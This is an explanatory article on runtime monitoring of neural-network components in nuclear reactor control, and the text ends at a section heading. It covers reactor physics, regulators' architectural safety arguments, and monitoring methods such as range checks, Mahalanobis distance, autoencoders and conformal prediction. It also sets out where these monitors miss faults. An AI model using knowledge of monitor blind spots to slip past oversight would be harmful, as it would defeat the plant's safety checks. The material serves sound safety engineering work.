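# Runtime monitoring of AI components in nuclear control systems

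## Reactor control, reactor protection and where AI enters

Runtime monitoring of an AI component means checking it while it works. A separate function, the monitor, reads the inputs to a trained model such as a neural network, the model's internal state, its outputs or the plant's response to them. It raises an alarm or intervenes when one of these looks wrong. In a nuclear power plant, the model might recommend a power change to an operator, adjust a conventional controller or move the reactor's control rods. Monitors matter because the model's designers cannot yet show by testing how often it will fail. How a monitor can help depends on how the reactor behaves and on the plant's existing control and shutdown equipment.

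### How a pressurised water reactor holds its power

The pressurised water reactor (PWR) is the most common type of power reactor. Uranium nuclei in its fuel absorb neutrons and split, which releases heat and more neutrons. Water under high pressure carries the heat to steam generators, where water in a separate circuit boils into steam that drives the turbine. The pressurised water also slows the neutrons, which makes them far more likely to split other nuclei. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a typical design, by the American manufacturer Westinghouse, in its *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* for trainees.

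The central quantity is the multiplication factor, k, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. At k = 1 the reactor is critical and its power is steady. Reactivity, ρ = (k − 1)/k, measures how far the reactor is from critical. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Engineers express reactivity in hundred-thousandths, or pcm, so a reactivity of 0.01 is 1,000 pcm.

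Operators change reactivity in two main ways. Control rods contain a strong neutron absorber, so pushing them into the core lowers reactivity and withdrawing them raises it. Boric acid dissolved in the cooling water absorbs neutrons evenly throughout the core, and operators remove it gradually as the fuel burns up.

A reactor is controllable only because some of its neutrons emerge late. More than 99% are prompt neutrons, which emerge almost instantly from a fission and live for about 0.0001 seconds. If all neutrons were prompt, a multiplication factor of 1.001 would increase the power by a factor of about 2.7 every tenth of a second. But in uranium-235 fuel, some 0.7% of neutrons appear about 13 seconds late because they come from the radioactive decay of fission products. These delayed neutrons raise the average generation time to about 0.1 seconds. Adding 175 pcm to a critical reactor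 then makes its power grow tenfold in a minute, which is slow enough for people and machines to follow. At a multiplication factor of about 1.007, the reactor would sustain itself on prompt neutrons alone, and the NRC describes it as uncontrollable by normal means.

The reactor also largely corrects itself. Hotter fuel captures more neutrons without splitting, and hotter water is less dense and slows fewer of them, so a rise in temperature normally pushes power back down. In an NRC example, the turbine load drops from 60% to 50%. The turbine draws less heat, so the water warms. Each extra degree Fahrenheit removes 20 pcm of reactivity, and each 1% fall in reactor power adds back 10 pcm as the fuel cools. Without any control rod movement, the plant settles at 50% power with water 5°F (about 3°C) warmer.

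The size of these effects changes over the life of a fuel load. Above roughly 1,400 parts per million of boron, the water's effect becomes positive, although the fuel's effect stays negative and is stronger. If a neural network is trained on data from late in the fuel cycle, when there is little boron, the plant could therefore behave somewhat differently after refuelling than it did in the training data.

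### From sensor to rod

Reactor power follows the turbine largely on its own, so the control rods are routinely used to keep the coolant at its target temperature. This target rises with load, as the NRC's *Introduction to Pressurized Water Reactor Generating Systems* explains. The control system calculates the target from the steam pressure at the turbine and compares it with the highest average temperature measured in the coolant. According to the NRC manual's chapter on rod control, the size of the difference determines how fast the rods move, and its sign determines whether they move in or out.

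The rod control system then converts the speed demand into rod movement. In *Rodline* (2025), a commercial system from the French reactor manufacturer Framatome, a control cabinet receives the demand along with manual commands from the control room and authorisation signals from the protection system. A logic unit called the cycler uses these inputs to determine current settings, and power converters supply those currents to the magnetic coils that grip and step the rods. The rod movement changes reactivity, which changes power and temperature, and the sensors measure the new values.

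A loop like this can do the wrong thing even when every part of the controller works. Unofficial operator study notes, *AB.ROD-0003 — Continuous Rod Motion*, include a training scenario in which one turbine pressure channel fails low. Low pressure implies low load and therefore a low target temperature, so the controller treats water at the correct temperature as too hot. The rods drive in at 72 steps a minute until the operator switches to manual. The notes are a weak source on any particular plant, but the mechanism follows from the design, and a neural network that replaced the controller would be exposed to it too.

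### Why protection stands apart from control

The protection system has a much simpler task. It compares measurements with fixed limits and trips the reactor (shuts it down rapidly) when a measurement reaches its limit. In the Westinghouse design, electricity for the rod drives passes through two trip breakers in series. Opening either breaker cuts the current to the coils that hold the rods, and all the rods fall into the core by gravity. A loss of electrical power, which is a common fault, also shuts the reactor down this way.

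Reactor control and protection systems are designed differently because they fail in different ways. A control system works continuously and must produce a graded response, and its mistakes usually show up soon, for example as a drifting temperature. A protection system gives only a yes-or-no output and may wait years for a real demand, so a fault can stay hidden until the plant needs it. Designers therefore keep protection systems simple, duplicate them, test them regularly and limit their connections with the control system.

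Safety classification turns this difference into requirements. Regulators and designers grade each function by how much safety depends on it, and the grade determines how rigorously engineers must build and verify the equipment. British practice, for example, uses categories A, B and C, and a trip that prevents a serious accident belongs in category A. Ordinary rod control ranks much lower. One US safety report on a boiling water reactor, the other main type of water-cooled reactor, describes it in a chapter titled *Control Systems Not Required for Safety*. For another boiling water design, the NRC's *General Electric Systems Technology Manual* classes rod control as a power generation system, though the same system also blocks rod movements in potentially unsafe conditions. So a control system with a low grade can still affect safety, and its failure can create conditions that the protection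 system must respond to.

Five terms describe how the layers work together:

- Defence in depth is the use of successive layers, so that a later one contains the failure of an earlier one. If the rod controller lets the reactor overheat, the trip shuts it down.
- Redundancy is the provision of more units than the function strictly needs, such as two trip breakers where one would do.
- Diversity is the use of different methods, equipment or teams, so that one mistake does not defeat every layer. Rods and dissolved boron both absorb neutrons, but they reach the core by quite different routes.
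- A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more layers for the same reason. Neutron detectors outside the core supply both control and protection, so a shared calibration error could mislead both.
- The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a protective function does not work when the plant needs it. A breaker that sticks on one trip signal in 1,000 has a probability of 0.001.

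Redundancy improves reliability less when a single error can disable both breakers. Suppose each breaker sticks once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both stick together once in a million demands. But if a single maintenance error disables both once in 10,000 demands, the pair fails about a hundred times as often. Diversity also has limits, because a backup that works differently must still work in time. As the fuel cools after a trip, reactivity rises again, and the NRC notes that adding boron is too slow to offset this, so the rods have to do it.

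### Three roles for an AI component

Most uses of AI in nuclear plants are still pilots, according to *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in September 2025. An AI component could take one of three roles in the control loop.

An AI component can advise an operator. A model might detect an abnormal trend in coolant temperature and recommend a small rod movement, which happens only if the operator approves it. This approval protects the plant only as far as the operator has the time and knowledge to spot bad advice.

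AI can also tune a conventional controller, a possibility the IAEA raises too. One example is the controller for steam generator water level. When the turbine suddenly draws more steam, the water in the generator swells, and the level reads high just as more feedwater is needed. A controller that acted on this reading immediately would cut the flow. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual* describes a lag that delays the level signal until the swelling passes. An AI component could adjust the length of that lag. A poorly chosen lag might do no visible harm for weeks, then allow the wrong response at the next large load change.

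In the third role, the AI component commands an actuator. A neural network could replace the calculation that turns a temperature difference into a rod speed, while the cycler, the power converters and the trip breakers stay conventional. An error in the network's output then reaches the plant within one cycle of the control loop.

The consultancy Adelard's report for the UK's nuclear regulator, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), grades AI roles by autonomy. Its scale runs from information through advice and limited control to full autonomy. Tuning a setting within a preset range and driving a single actuator both count as limited control, where an operator can still veto an action. Adelard recommends developing assurance methods for the lower levels before attempting full autonomy. It also warns that a learned controller may be unusually sensitive to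 input noise and may oscillate when the signal is practically constant. Such oscillation would make control rods step back and forth needlessly.

### Where a monitor can attach

The loop offers four places to check an AI component. Adelard names monitors for the first three and adds that others may have to work at the level of the whole system. Applied to a network that sets rod speed, they look like this:

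| Point on the loop | Monitor | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Environment monitor | Whether temperature, pressure and neutron readings resemble the conditions the network was built for |
| Internals | Health monitor | Whether the network's internal state or confidence shows signs of trouble |
| Outputs | Behaviour monitor | Whether the demanded rod speed, or its predicted effect, stays within safe limits |
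| Plant response | System-level monitor | Whether power and temperature change as expected once the rods move |

The same points exist in the other two roles, except that the output is a recommendation on a screen or a new controller setting.

Monitoring earlier in the control loop gives more warning but less certainty that something is wrong. A check on the network's inputs can raise an alarm before the network produces an output, but an ordinary input can still lead to a bad command. A check on the plant's response catches a harmful error wherever it began, but only after the rods have moved. The existing protection system already monitors the plant's response, and its main intervention, a reactor trip, is drastic. Much of the case for monitoring the AI component itself is that an earlier, milder intervention could avoid the trip.

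In the nuclear literature, "AI monitoring" mostly means using AI to monitor the plant, whereas runtime monitoring in AI safety means monitoring the AI itself. The IAEA describes neural networks that check sensors at Egypt's second research reactor. Engineers train a separate network to estimate each measured signal, and a large gap between the estimate and the actual reading indicates a faulty sensor. The estimate can then replace the lost reading. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews many more examples, including networks that detect anomalies in reactor signals and models that track the distribution of power in the core.

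If a sensor-checking network also feeds its estimates to a rod controller, its output affects the reactor, so the network needs a monitor too. Adelard also accepts that some AI components may be so complex that only another AI system, perhaps a simpler one, can monitor them effectively.

### What makes a learned component different

Engineers write conventional control software from a specification and can trace each requirement to the code that meets it. A learned component's behaviour comes from its training data. Adelard points out that the data in effect become the specification, and that this is hard to avoid because if someone could state the right output for every input, ordinary software could probably do the job. Engineers can also learn less from testing than they are used to. A network's output can change abruptly between two similar inputs, so good results for both do not guarantee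 a good result for an input between them.

A neural network is also harder to repair than a conventional controller. An engineer who lengthens the lag in a level controller can see which signal the change affects and retest that part. Retraining a neural network to correct its response to one kind of load change can alter its response to any other, in ways that Adelard considers infeasible to predict for all but the simplest models. The whole component then needs retesting, as does any monitor that relies on the network's internal state, because a pattern that indicated a problem before retraining may no longer do so.

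## Why regulators look to the architecture for safety

An operator who wants to install equipment that affects nuclear safety must present a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is low enough. For conventional equipment, much of the argument rests on the equipment's own design, testing and failure rate. All of this evidence is weaker for a neural network, so the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC suggest in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that the assurance may have to come from the equipment around the AI.

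### From unknown failure rates to architecture

The regulators' argument starts from the fact that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. Nuclear designers rely on failure probabilities to estimate how often a fault will lead to an accident. They multiply the frequency of the fault by the probability that the protective function fails on demand.

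The number is missing partly because nobody can yet trace clearly how a network's output follows from its inputs, which makes the cause of a failure hard to find. Some AI systems also keep learning in service, so earlier test results soon go out of date. Adelard thinks that in most cases it is infeasible to show that every future change in such a system would be safe. Its report mostly assumes that training ends before the component enters service.

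CNSC, ONR and NRC say that testing alone cannot fill the gap either, because the number of possible internal states grows with a system's complexity and is extremely large in most AI systems. This reasoning is incomplete because statistical testing does not depend on internal states. If a network handles 30,000 randomly chosen demands without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that its probability of failure per demand is below 1 in 10,000.

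But that result holds only if the test demands resemble the real ones. Adelard points out that plant records contain few faults, although safety often depends most on the component during a fault. Simulators can supply more examples, but they simplify the plant, and it is hard to predict how this affects a trained network. Developers also often split one data set for training and testing, so a systematic flaw in the data affects both parts and the test does not reveal it. In many applications, a person must also decide whether each output is right. The count of successful tests returns to zero whenever engineers retrain the network.

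The usual British route for justifying safety software has similar problems. It requires evidence of "production excellence", meaning that the developers followed good practice from specification to commissioning. It also requires "independent confidence-building measures", a separate, thorough assessment of whether the system is fit for its purpose. Adelard notes that AI developers have no settled good practice to follow, and that following one might not remove a network's errors. Independent assessors can do little with a trained network except test it as a black box.

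CNSC, ONR and NRC reason that if the AI component cannot provide the assurance, it may have to come from the architecture. Conventional parts that restrict the AI's outputs may eliminate the consequences of a failure, even one that nobody predicted. Where uncertainty remains, the regulators advise designers to consider whether the plant can tolerate the consequences or whether a sufficiently reliable independent system can manage them.

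An independent monitor appeals to regulators because it can stop most of a network's harmful commands. For example, if a network issues a harmful rod command 12 times a year and the monitor misses one such command in 1,000, a harmful command gets through about once in 83 years. If the monitor is simple and conventional, engineers can support the figure of 1 in 1,000 with established methods.

Designers still need an upper limit on the network's error rate. If the network issues 12 harmful commands a day, one gets through about every 83 days. The architecture therefore reduces what they must prove about the AI component but does not eliminate it. The regulators accept that designers need to understand how the AI can fail before they rely on other equipment to contain the failure.

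### When the architecture has to carry the load

The need for other equipment depends on the use. CNSC, ONR and NRC sort uses of AI into four regions, according to how much a failure matters and how much autonomy the AI has:

| | People can check the output before use | People have little or no time to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety** | Region 3: for example, tools that help to design or maintain safety systems | Region 4: for example, AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |
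| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Region 1: advice on minor matters | Region 2: automatic action on minor matters |

A network that sets rod speed fits region 4. An operator could in principle check each command, but not within one cycle of the control loop. The regulators conclude that in this region, either the AI must work properly or more robust equipment must be able to mitigate its failure. The case for monitors and limits is strongest here because nobody can yet demonstrate to the usual standard that the AI will work properly.

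In region 3, people have time to check the output, but an error they miss could stay hidden in a safety system for years. It could also become a common-cause failure if several reactors use the same tool.

AI systems in the lower regions can still affect reactor safety. In one of the regulators' examples, an AI system with no connection to the reactor's safety equipment analyses maintenance data from the turbine plant and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and because each turbine trip can lead to a reactor trip, the protection system faces more demands than its designers intended. The four-region chart is therefore a guide to where scrutiny should go, and the regulators do not claim that it measures risk.

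### Boundaries, monitoring and modules

In their chapter on architecture, CNSC, ONR and NRC discuss how designers can set a boundary that defines what data the AI component receives and what it can affect. Designers can restrict its data sources, put conventional limits on its inputs and outputs, and isolate it from other systems. If every output within the limits is safe, people can rely on the equipment that enforces the limits.

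Monitoring should cover both the AI system and the physical plant. The regulators' examples include tracking the model's accuracy, error rate, computing efficiency and bias, and looking for attempts to manipulate it. Some of these measures help little inside a control loop. Engineers can measure accuracy only when they know the right answer, and they may learn that only after the plant has responded. Accuracy records can show over several weeks that a network is getting worse, but they may come too late to stop a single bad rod command, which a monitor must check before the rods move. The regulators add that boundaries can reduce the monitoring needed, since a component with few possible outputs has fewer ways to go wrong.

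Modularisation means dividing an AI system into smaller parts, each with a defined function. One network might estimate conditions in the core while another sets the control rod speed. Engineers could then compare the estimate with instrument readings and trace a bad command to the module that produced it. A single large network may not produce an intermediate estimate to check.

Modules also make reuse tempting. The regulators give the example of a vision system that detects fires in an auxiliary building. Moving it to a room of safety equipment would require a new assessment of the room's conditions and the system's limits, because its developers did not train it for that room.

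The chapter is only two pages long. It sets no target for a monitor's reliability and does not define how separate the monitor must be from the AI, so a designer could follow all its advice and still have a weak monitor.

### Three claims an operator can make

Adelard takes the argument closer to an actual safety case. It identifies three claims that an operator could make about an AI component:

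- The plant can tolerate any failure of the AI.
- A failure could cause a hazard, but other equipment or people prevent it.
- A failure could cause a hazard, but the AI prevents or reduces greater risks.

The controller for steam generator water level shows which of these need a monitor. A hypothetical AI component is allowed to set the controller's lag, the delay that keeps the controller from reacting to a misleading level reading, anywhere between 5 and 20 seconds.

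Engineers might be able to show that the water level stays within limits for every lag in the allowed range, in every operating condition, even if the lag jumps back and forth. A conventional limiter would block any value outside that range. The plant could then tolerate any failure of the AI without a monitor to decide whether a particular lag is right, because the controller could safely use any value the limiter let through.

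Adelard observes that a random number generator with the same limits as the AI would be equally safe. The operator must therefore also show that the AI is better than a conventional alternative.

Suppose that a lag of 20 seconds is safe at high power but lets the water level fall too far at low power. A fixed limit would have to exclude long lags at every power level, which would remove much of the benefit of tuning. The operator could instead claim that other equipment prevents the hazard. This claim needs a monitor, or a person in the same role, to compare each proposed lag with the current power and switch to a preset value if the combination is unsafe.

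Even the best practicable monitor may miss some bad choices, perhaps because they cause harm only during a rare combination of faults. The operator would then have to argue that better tuning prevents more trouble than these errors cause. CNSC, ONR and NRC give a clearer example of this trade-off. A robot that handles hazardous material in a glove box (a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves) might damage the containment, but that risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose workers avoid.

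A claim that the AI's benefits outweigh its risks does not logically require a monitor. But British operators must reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so an operator who left out a practicable monitor would have to explain why. Adelard expects real safety cases to claim both that monitors prevent some hazards and that the AI's benefits outweigh the remaining risks.

### Would a good enough monitor replace the AI?

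One objection to relying on a monitor is that if a conventional system can tell whether the AI's output is right, it must know the right output, so the plant could use that system instead of the AI. Adelard accepts this objection for any system that could determine the correct output for every input.

A monitor, however, may only need to judge whether an action is safe, which can be much simpler than finding the best action. For example, a controller that plans rod movements over 20 time steps, and can insert, hold or withdraw the rods at each step, has 3²⁰ possible plans, or about 3.5 billion. Finding the plan with the smallest temperature swing could take a sophisticated search. A monitor can check one proposed plan by simulating it once and comparing the predicted power and temperature with fixed limits.

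Adelard gives similar examples, including testing a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin, which is a computer model of the plant. It notes that an AI system used for design work may fail most of the time and still be useful, provided that engineers can recognise the one good design among the failures. A plant controller has less room for error, because a fallback must act each time a monitor rejects a command, and if rejections are frequent, the fallback is effectively running the plant.

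Conventional monitoring fails when judging the safety of an AI component's output is as hard as the component's original task. For example, if a network detects early signs of a coolant leak that conventional instruments miss, a conventional monitor cannot tell whether the network is correct when it reports no leak. Adelard expects this difficulty where AI performs a function that nothing else could practicably perform. These uses typically also have the greatest potential benefit.

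A monitor that checks rod movements one at a time may also approve a series of steps that are each safe but together leave the reactor with no safe next move. For a fully autonomous AI system that acts on several connected plant systems, Adelard thinks it unlikely that anyone could list all the possible sequences, let alone determine which are safe. Without that information, a monitor could only react once the plant entered an unsafe state.

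Designers can make the monitor's task easier by restricting the AI to a smaller range of actions, but each restriction reduces the benefit of using AI. They could also use a second, simpler AI component as the monitor, such as the decision tree Adelard suggests, but they would then have to justify that component's failure rate.

The objection still partly applies even where safety is easy to check. If a conventional controller is good enough to take over from the AI at any moment, it may well be good enough to run the plant all the time. The AI is then worth using only if it performs better, for example by keeping temperatures steadier during load changes, and if that improvement outweighs the added complexity of the network, its monitor and the switching between controllers. Adelard doubts that a marginal improvement on some inputs would be enough, particularly if the AI brings significant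 new ways to fail. More spurious trips could cancel the benefit altogether.

CNSC, ONR and NRC note that engineering standards call for technology that is as simple as possible, because engineers can analyse its failures and fewer unknown failures remain. AI could needlessly complicate a straightforward system, and the regulators say it may not be the appropriate solution. This is a strong argument against using AI at all in a temperature control loop that already works well. The argument is weaker for tasks that conventional controllers do badly or that expose people to radiation.

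### What binds an operator now

None of this advice requires an operator to install a monitor. CNSC, ONR and NRC state that their paper is not a set of requirements or guidance. If one of them accepts a particular use of AI, the others do not have to accept it. Adelard's report is a consultant's advice to ONR.

Operators have a general duty to show that they control their plants' risks. They must also meet existing rules for nuclear equipment, such as the US design criteria on separating protection from control. Where no standard covers an AI system, the three regulators suggest a gap analysis, in which the operator finds the closest existing standards, identifies where they do not fit the AI and chooses measures to manage the remaining risk. These measures can include conventional systems, to which existing standards fully apply. A simple monitor therefore has a practical advantage over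 the AI it checks, because engineers can build the monitor to a standard such as IEC 60880, which is an international standard for software in the most important nuclear safety functions.

The newer international documents on AI add few firm requirements for monitors. The most relevant is ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, on AI and functional safety, the field concerned with equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm. According to Adelard's summary, it covers AI within safety functions, the use of AI to develop safety functions, and conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe. The regulators have the last of these in mind. But the document is a technical report, which ISO and IEC use to provide information rather than set requirements.

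Two other ISO documents are less directly relevant to nuclear control systems. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, including continuous review of its performance, and ISO/PAS 8800:2024 applies to road vehicles. The IAEA's publications are advisory too. Its 2022 report surveys AI across nuclear science, from medicine to fusion, and its September 2025 publication offers considerations for deploying AI in power plants. In its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (March 2026), Adelard still judged AI standards too immature to be a solid basis for assessing a deployed system.

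The Southwest Research Institute, a US research contractor, reviewed the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides for the agency to find places where AI does not fit, and reported in October 2024. Summarising the results, the NRC calls the regulatory framework "generally sufficient" but says some areas may need clarification.

Matt Dennis, a data scientist at the agency, gave more detail in a September 2025 presentation, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*. The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides and grouped them into eight categories. The categories include rules that imply manual action, initial test programmes that may omit AI, periodic testing and monitoring, and software for critical applications. Of the institute's six recommendations, the most relevant to runtime monitoring was for guidance on fail-safe design and detection in safety systems. Others concerned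 data quality, testing for rare events and a pilot programme.

An NRC working group then considered nine ways to respond. It preferred five forms of guidance, from an internal desk guide for staff to a universal regulatory guide on AI. Its least preferred options included new regulations, reliance on AI standards from professional bodies and no change. In February, Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) had quoted Dennis on the possibility of one central guide, but by September the group was recommending that each technical area choose its own form of guidance, starting with areas where AI would soon affect regulated activities. Dennis acknowledged that without guidance in the meantime, neither applicants nor reviewers can easily tell whether an application is complete.

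Little appears to have changed in the US since then. On a page updated on 5 November 2026, the NRC still describes its framework as generally sufficient. The page lists research, workshops and a joint project with France and Germany on using language-processing software to analyse event reports, but no new guide to AI in plant control. The NRC calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, on the page, a term it adopted after Executive Order 14434.

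Adelard proposes an order for introducing AI in the UK, based partly on how well monitors and hard limits can contain it. The order would start with AI that cannot interfere with safety functions, such as a system that predicts maintenance needs. Safety-related components would follow where monitors can catch most failures, such as a controller with hard limits on its output or an AI trip function backed up by a conventional one. Components that are difficult to monitor would be acceptable only if the consequences of failure were low enough, for instance because the plant could return to a safe state. Safety-critical AI would come last, and Adelard thinks it may prove infeasible in some applications.

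Adelard's risk ratings also depend on whether a failure would be noticed. A component with a minor effect on safety functions is rated low risk if conventional monitors or operators can easily detect its failures, and medium risk if its errors are plausible enough to go unnoticed. A component with a significant effect is rated medium risk in the first case and high risk in the second.

The programme has three overlapping phases. Adelard places the nuclear industry early in the first, which is one to two years of research. It expects the first AI components in undemanding roles within one to five years, and more critical uses, such as AI in control rooms, within three to ten. Both timelines depend on how much the industry wants AI and how fast the research goes. One question for that research is how much monitors and hard limits can reduce risk, so an operator who installs them today has no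 agreed figure for risk reduction to claim.

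## Monitoring the AI's inputs and internal state

Environment monitors check a network's inputs and health monitors check its internal state, so both can act before a command reaches the plant. Neither examines the command itself. Both depend on the assumption that a network is more likely to go wrong when its inputs are unfamiliar or its internal state is unusual, which is often but not always true.

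### Range, rate and cross-checks

The simplest environment monitor compares each input with fixed limits. Many plant instruments send a current of 4 to 20 milliamperes, so a broken wire, which gives zero, is immediately out of range. But a turbine pressure channel can also fail to a value that the turbine produces at low load, which a range check accepts. A rate check, which limits how far a reading may move between samples, catches the sudden drop. Neither check catches a sensor that loses 1% of its reading each week.

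A cross-check compares readings that should agree. If two channels measuring the same pressure disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. With a third channel, the monitor can use the middle value.

Cross-checks can also use the physics that links different quantities. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) describes such rules for catching falsified data at PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University. One rule flags a change of more than 0.7 cm in a second in a control rod's measured position when the rod drive is not signalling movement in that direction. Another compares the change in the neutron count with a separate reading of its rate of change. A third flags large swings in that rate while no rod is moving.

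The team tested the rules by splicing recordings of a shutdown into data from steady operation. When only the neutron count was false, the second rule flagged every anomalous point. When the rate was false as well, the two signals matched and the rule flagged nothing. The third rule still caught anomalous points, but only about a quarter of them. A cross-check therefore depends on how separate the compared signals are. The team found no usable rule for the opposite case, in which a rod moves and the neutrons barely respond, because checking for it produced too many false alarms. Such a rule would have been valuable for monitoring a network that moves rods.

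An environment monitor can apply similar rules to the plant's overall condition. If engineers built a network for 50% to 100% power with all coolant pumps running, the monitor can check the power level and the pumps directly. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that most monitors of this domain consist of explicit rules, which engineers can verify and certify. The rules come from the design and need no training data.

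Writing down the whole domain is difficult. Adelard notes that a requirement such as "suitable lighting" for a camera may be too vague to check automatically. Plant signals are easier to specify because they are already numbers, but a list of limits can still allow combinations of readings that were not in the network's training data.

### Unusual combinations of normal readings

Suppose a network sets rod speed partly from reactor power and coolant temperature. Both rise with load, and in the training data their correlation is 0.95. Engineers standardise each signal by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so a reading of +2 is two standard deviations above average.

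Now suppose power reads +2 and temperature reads −2. A range check that allows values from −3 to +3 accepts both, but the training data contains nothing like this combination of high power and cool water. The cause could be a faulty temperature sensor or a real event such as a large steam leak, which overcools the water and pushes power up.

The Mahalanobis distance detects such combinations. It measures how far a set of readings lies from the average of the training data, allowing for how the signals normally vary together:

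D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current readings, μ is the list of their averages in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each signal varies and how it moves with the others. For two standardised signals with correlation r, the formula becomes:

D² = (x₁² − 2r·x₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − r²)

With readings of +2 and −2, this gives (4 + 7.6 + 4) / 0.0975 = 160. With both readings at +2, it gives only 4.1. When the signals follow a normal distribution, 99% of ordinary readings score below 9.2, so a monitor with that threshold rejects the first pair by a wide margin and accepts the second. The first pair scores so high because its readings differ by 4, while the gap between the two signals normally has a standard deviation of about 0.3.

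The method can rate conditions that are missing from the training data as normal. If the plant ran only at 50% and 100% power during training, the average lies near 75%, so that untested power level gets the most normal score. Engineers can reduce this problem by using a separate average and covariance for each operating state, or by measuring the distance to the nearest training examples.

Adding signals can also hide a fault. Suppose an odd pair of readings contributes 15 to the squared distance, which exceeds the 99% threshold of 9.2 for two signals. If the monitor also covers 18 unrelated signals, these add about 18 on average, for a total of 33. The 99% threshold for 20 signals is 37.6, so the monitor would often miss the fault.

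An alarm may also correctly indicate a change from the training data without indicating danger. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to balance a pole on a simulated cart and then changed the pole's mass. The cart's movements became statistically very different from those in training, but on average the network still kept the pole upright.

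In *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series*, Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues (2026) ran 29 anomaly detectors on 25 years of hourly data from the French nuclear plant at Blayais. They wanted early warning of debris clogging the cooling water filters, which had led to 20 reactor trips in six periods. Most detectors found the obvious clusters of events, but few found the isolated ones. Many also raised alarms during two scheduled shutdowns, which were unusual but harmless. The plant's owner, EDF, does not use any of the 29 detectors in operation.

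### Signs of trouble inside the network

A health monitor can start by checking the network's confidence in its output. Engineers can train a network to output a confidence value with each answer, derive one from the strength of the output signal, or check whether the answer stays stable when the input changes slightly. A network that sets rod speed might give an estimated margin of error with each demand, and the monitor would reject demands whose margin is too wide.

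Another approach is to train several networks and compare their outputs. In an ordinary situation, five networks might output rod speeds of 8, 9, 8, 7 and 8 steps a minute, a standard deviation of 0.7. In a strange one, they might output 2, 30, 11, 0 and 20, a standard deviation of 12.6. The training data did not determine the output in the second case, so each network extrapolated differently. But networks that share training data can also learn the same errors from it, so they may agree closely on a wrong answer.

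A monitor can also use an autoencoder to test whether a set of plant readings, or the activity inside the monitored network, is familiar. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the original. Engineers train it only on normal examples, so the difference between the input and its reconstruction, called the reconstruction error, should be small for normal patterns and large for unusual ones.

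*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (Kgolobe, Bokov and colleagues, 2026) used autoencoders to check measurements from SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor. At the start of each operating cycle, staff insert copper wires into the core to measure how the neutron flux varies with height, and a badly inserted wire distorts the profile. The data covered 92 cycles from 2009 to 2024, and experts labelled each profile as normal or abnormal.

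The autoencoders detected 73% and 57% of the abnormal profiles at two positions near the centre of the core, where 11% of their alarms were false. They detected 56% and 50% at two positions near the edge, where about a third of the alarms were false. Fewer neutrons reach the edge, so the measurements there are noisier. At one edge position, the average error on abnormal profiles was slightly below the alarm threshold. These figures probably overstate performance, because the researchers chose each threshold to give the best combined score on labelled examples. The autoencoders also ran offline on finished measurements, not in a control loop.

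*Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) describes how the error from an abnormal event can fall within the normal range of variation in noisy nuclear data. An autoencoder also learns links between all its inputs, so one bad sensor can raise the error on healthy ones. An operator who sees the alarm may then look for the fault in the wrong place.

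### Where to set the alarm

All these methods produce a score, and someone must decide how high it can go before the monitor acts. Conformal prediction sets that threshold from data without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution, such as the normal.

Engineers first collect n scores from normal operation that they did not use to train the monitor. This is the calibration set. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, α, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position k, where:

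k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 999 calibration scores and a false-alarm rate of 1%, k is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score. The score of a new normal reading then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold. *Plug-and-Play Physics-informed Learning using Uncertainty Quantified Port-Hamiltonian Models* (2025) uses such a threshold to detect out-of-distribution inputs, with the model's prediction error as the score.

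The guarantee covers only false alarms. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) explains that the calibration set contains only familiar data, so the method cannot bound how many unfamiliar inputs it will miss. For example, a monitor that assigned random scores would meet the 1% false-alarm guarantee but miss 99% of faults.

The 1% false-alarm rate is also an average, a limitation that *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) notes in work on a space launcher. If load changes take up 5% of operating time, the rate could be 0.5% in steady running and 10% during load changes. The average would still be about 1%, but the monitor would interrupt the network most often while the plant's load was changing.

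The guarantee depends on the new reading and the calibration readings being exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive plant readings break this condition even on a normal day, because each resembles the one before. A calibration set of 999 consecutive seconds covers less than 17 minutes of operation, perhaps all at one power level. Engineers can reduce the problem by drawing calibration readings from many separate runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, a March 2025 review, predicted that the method would become widely accepted in nuclear engineering but reported no known applications there yet.

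### When the plant no longer matches the data

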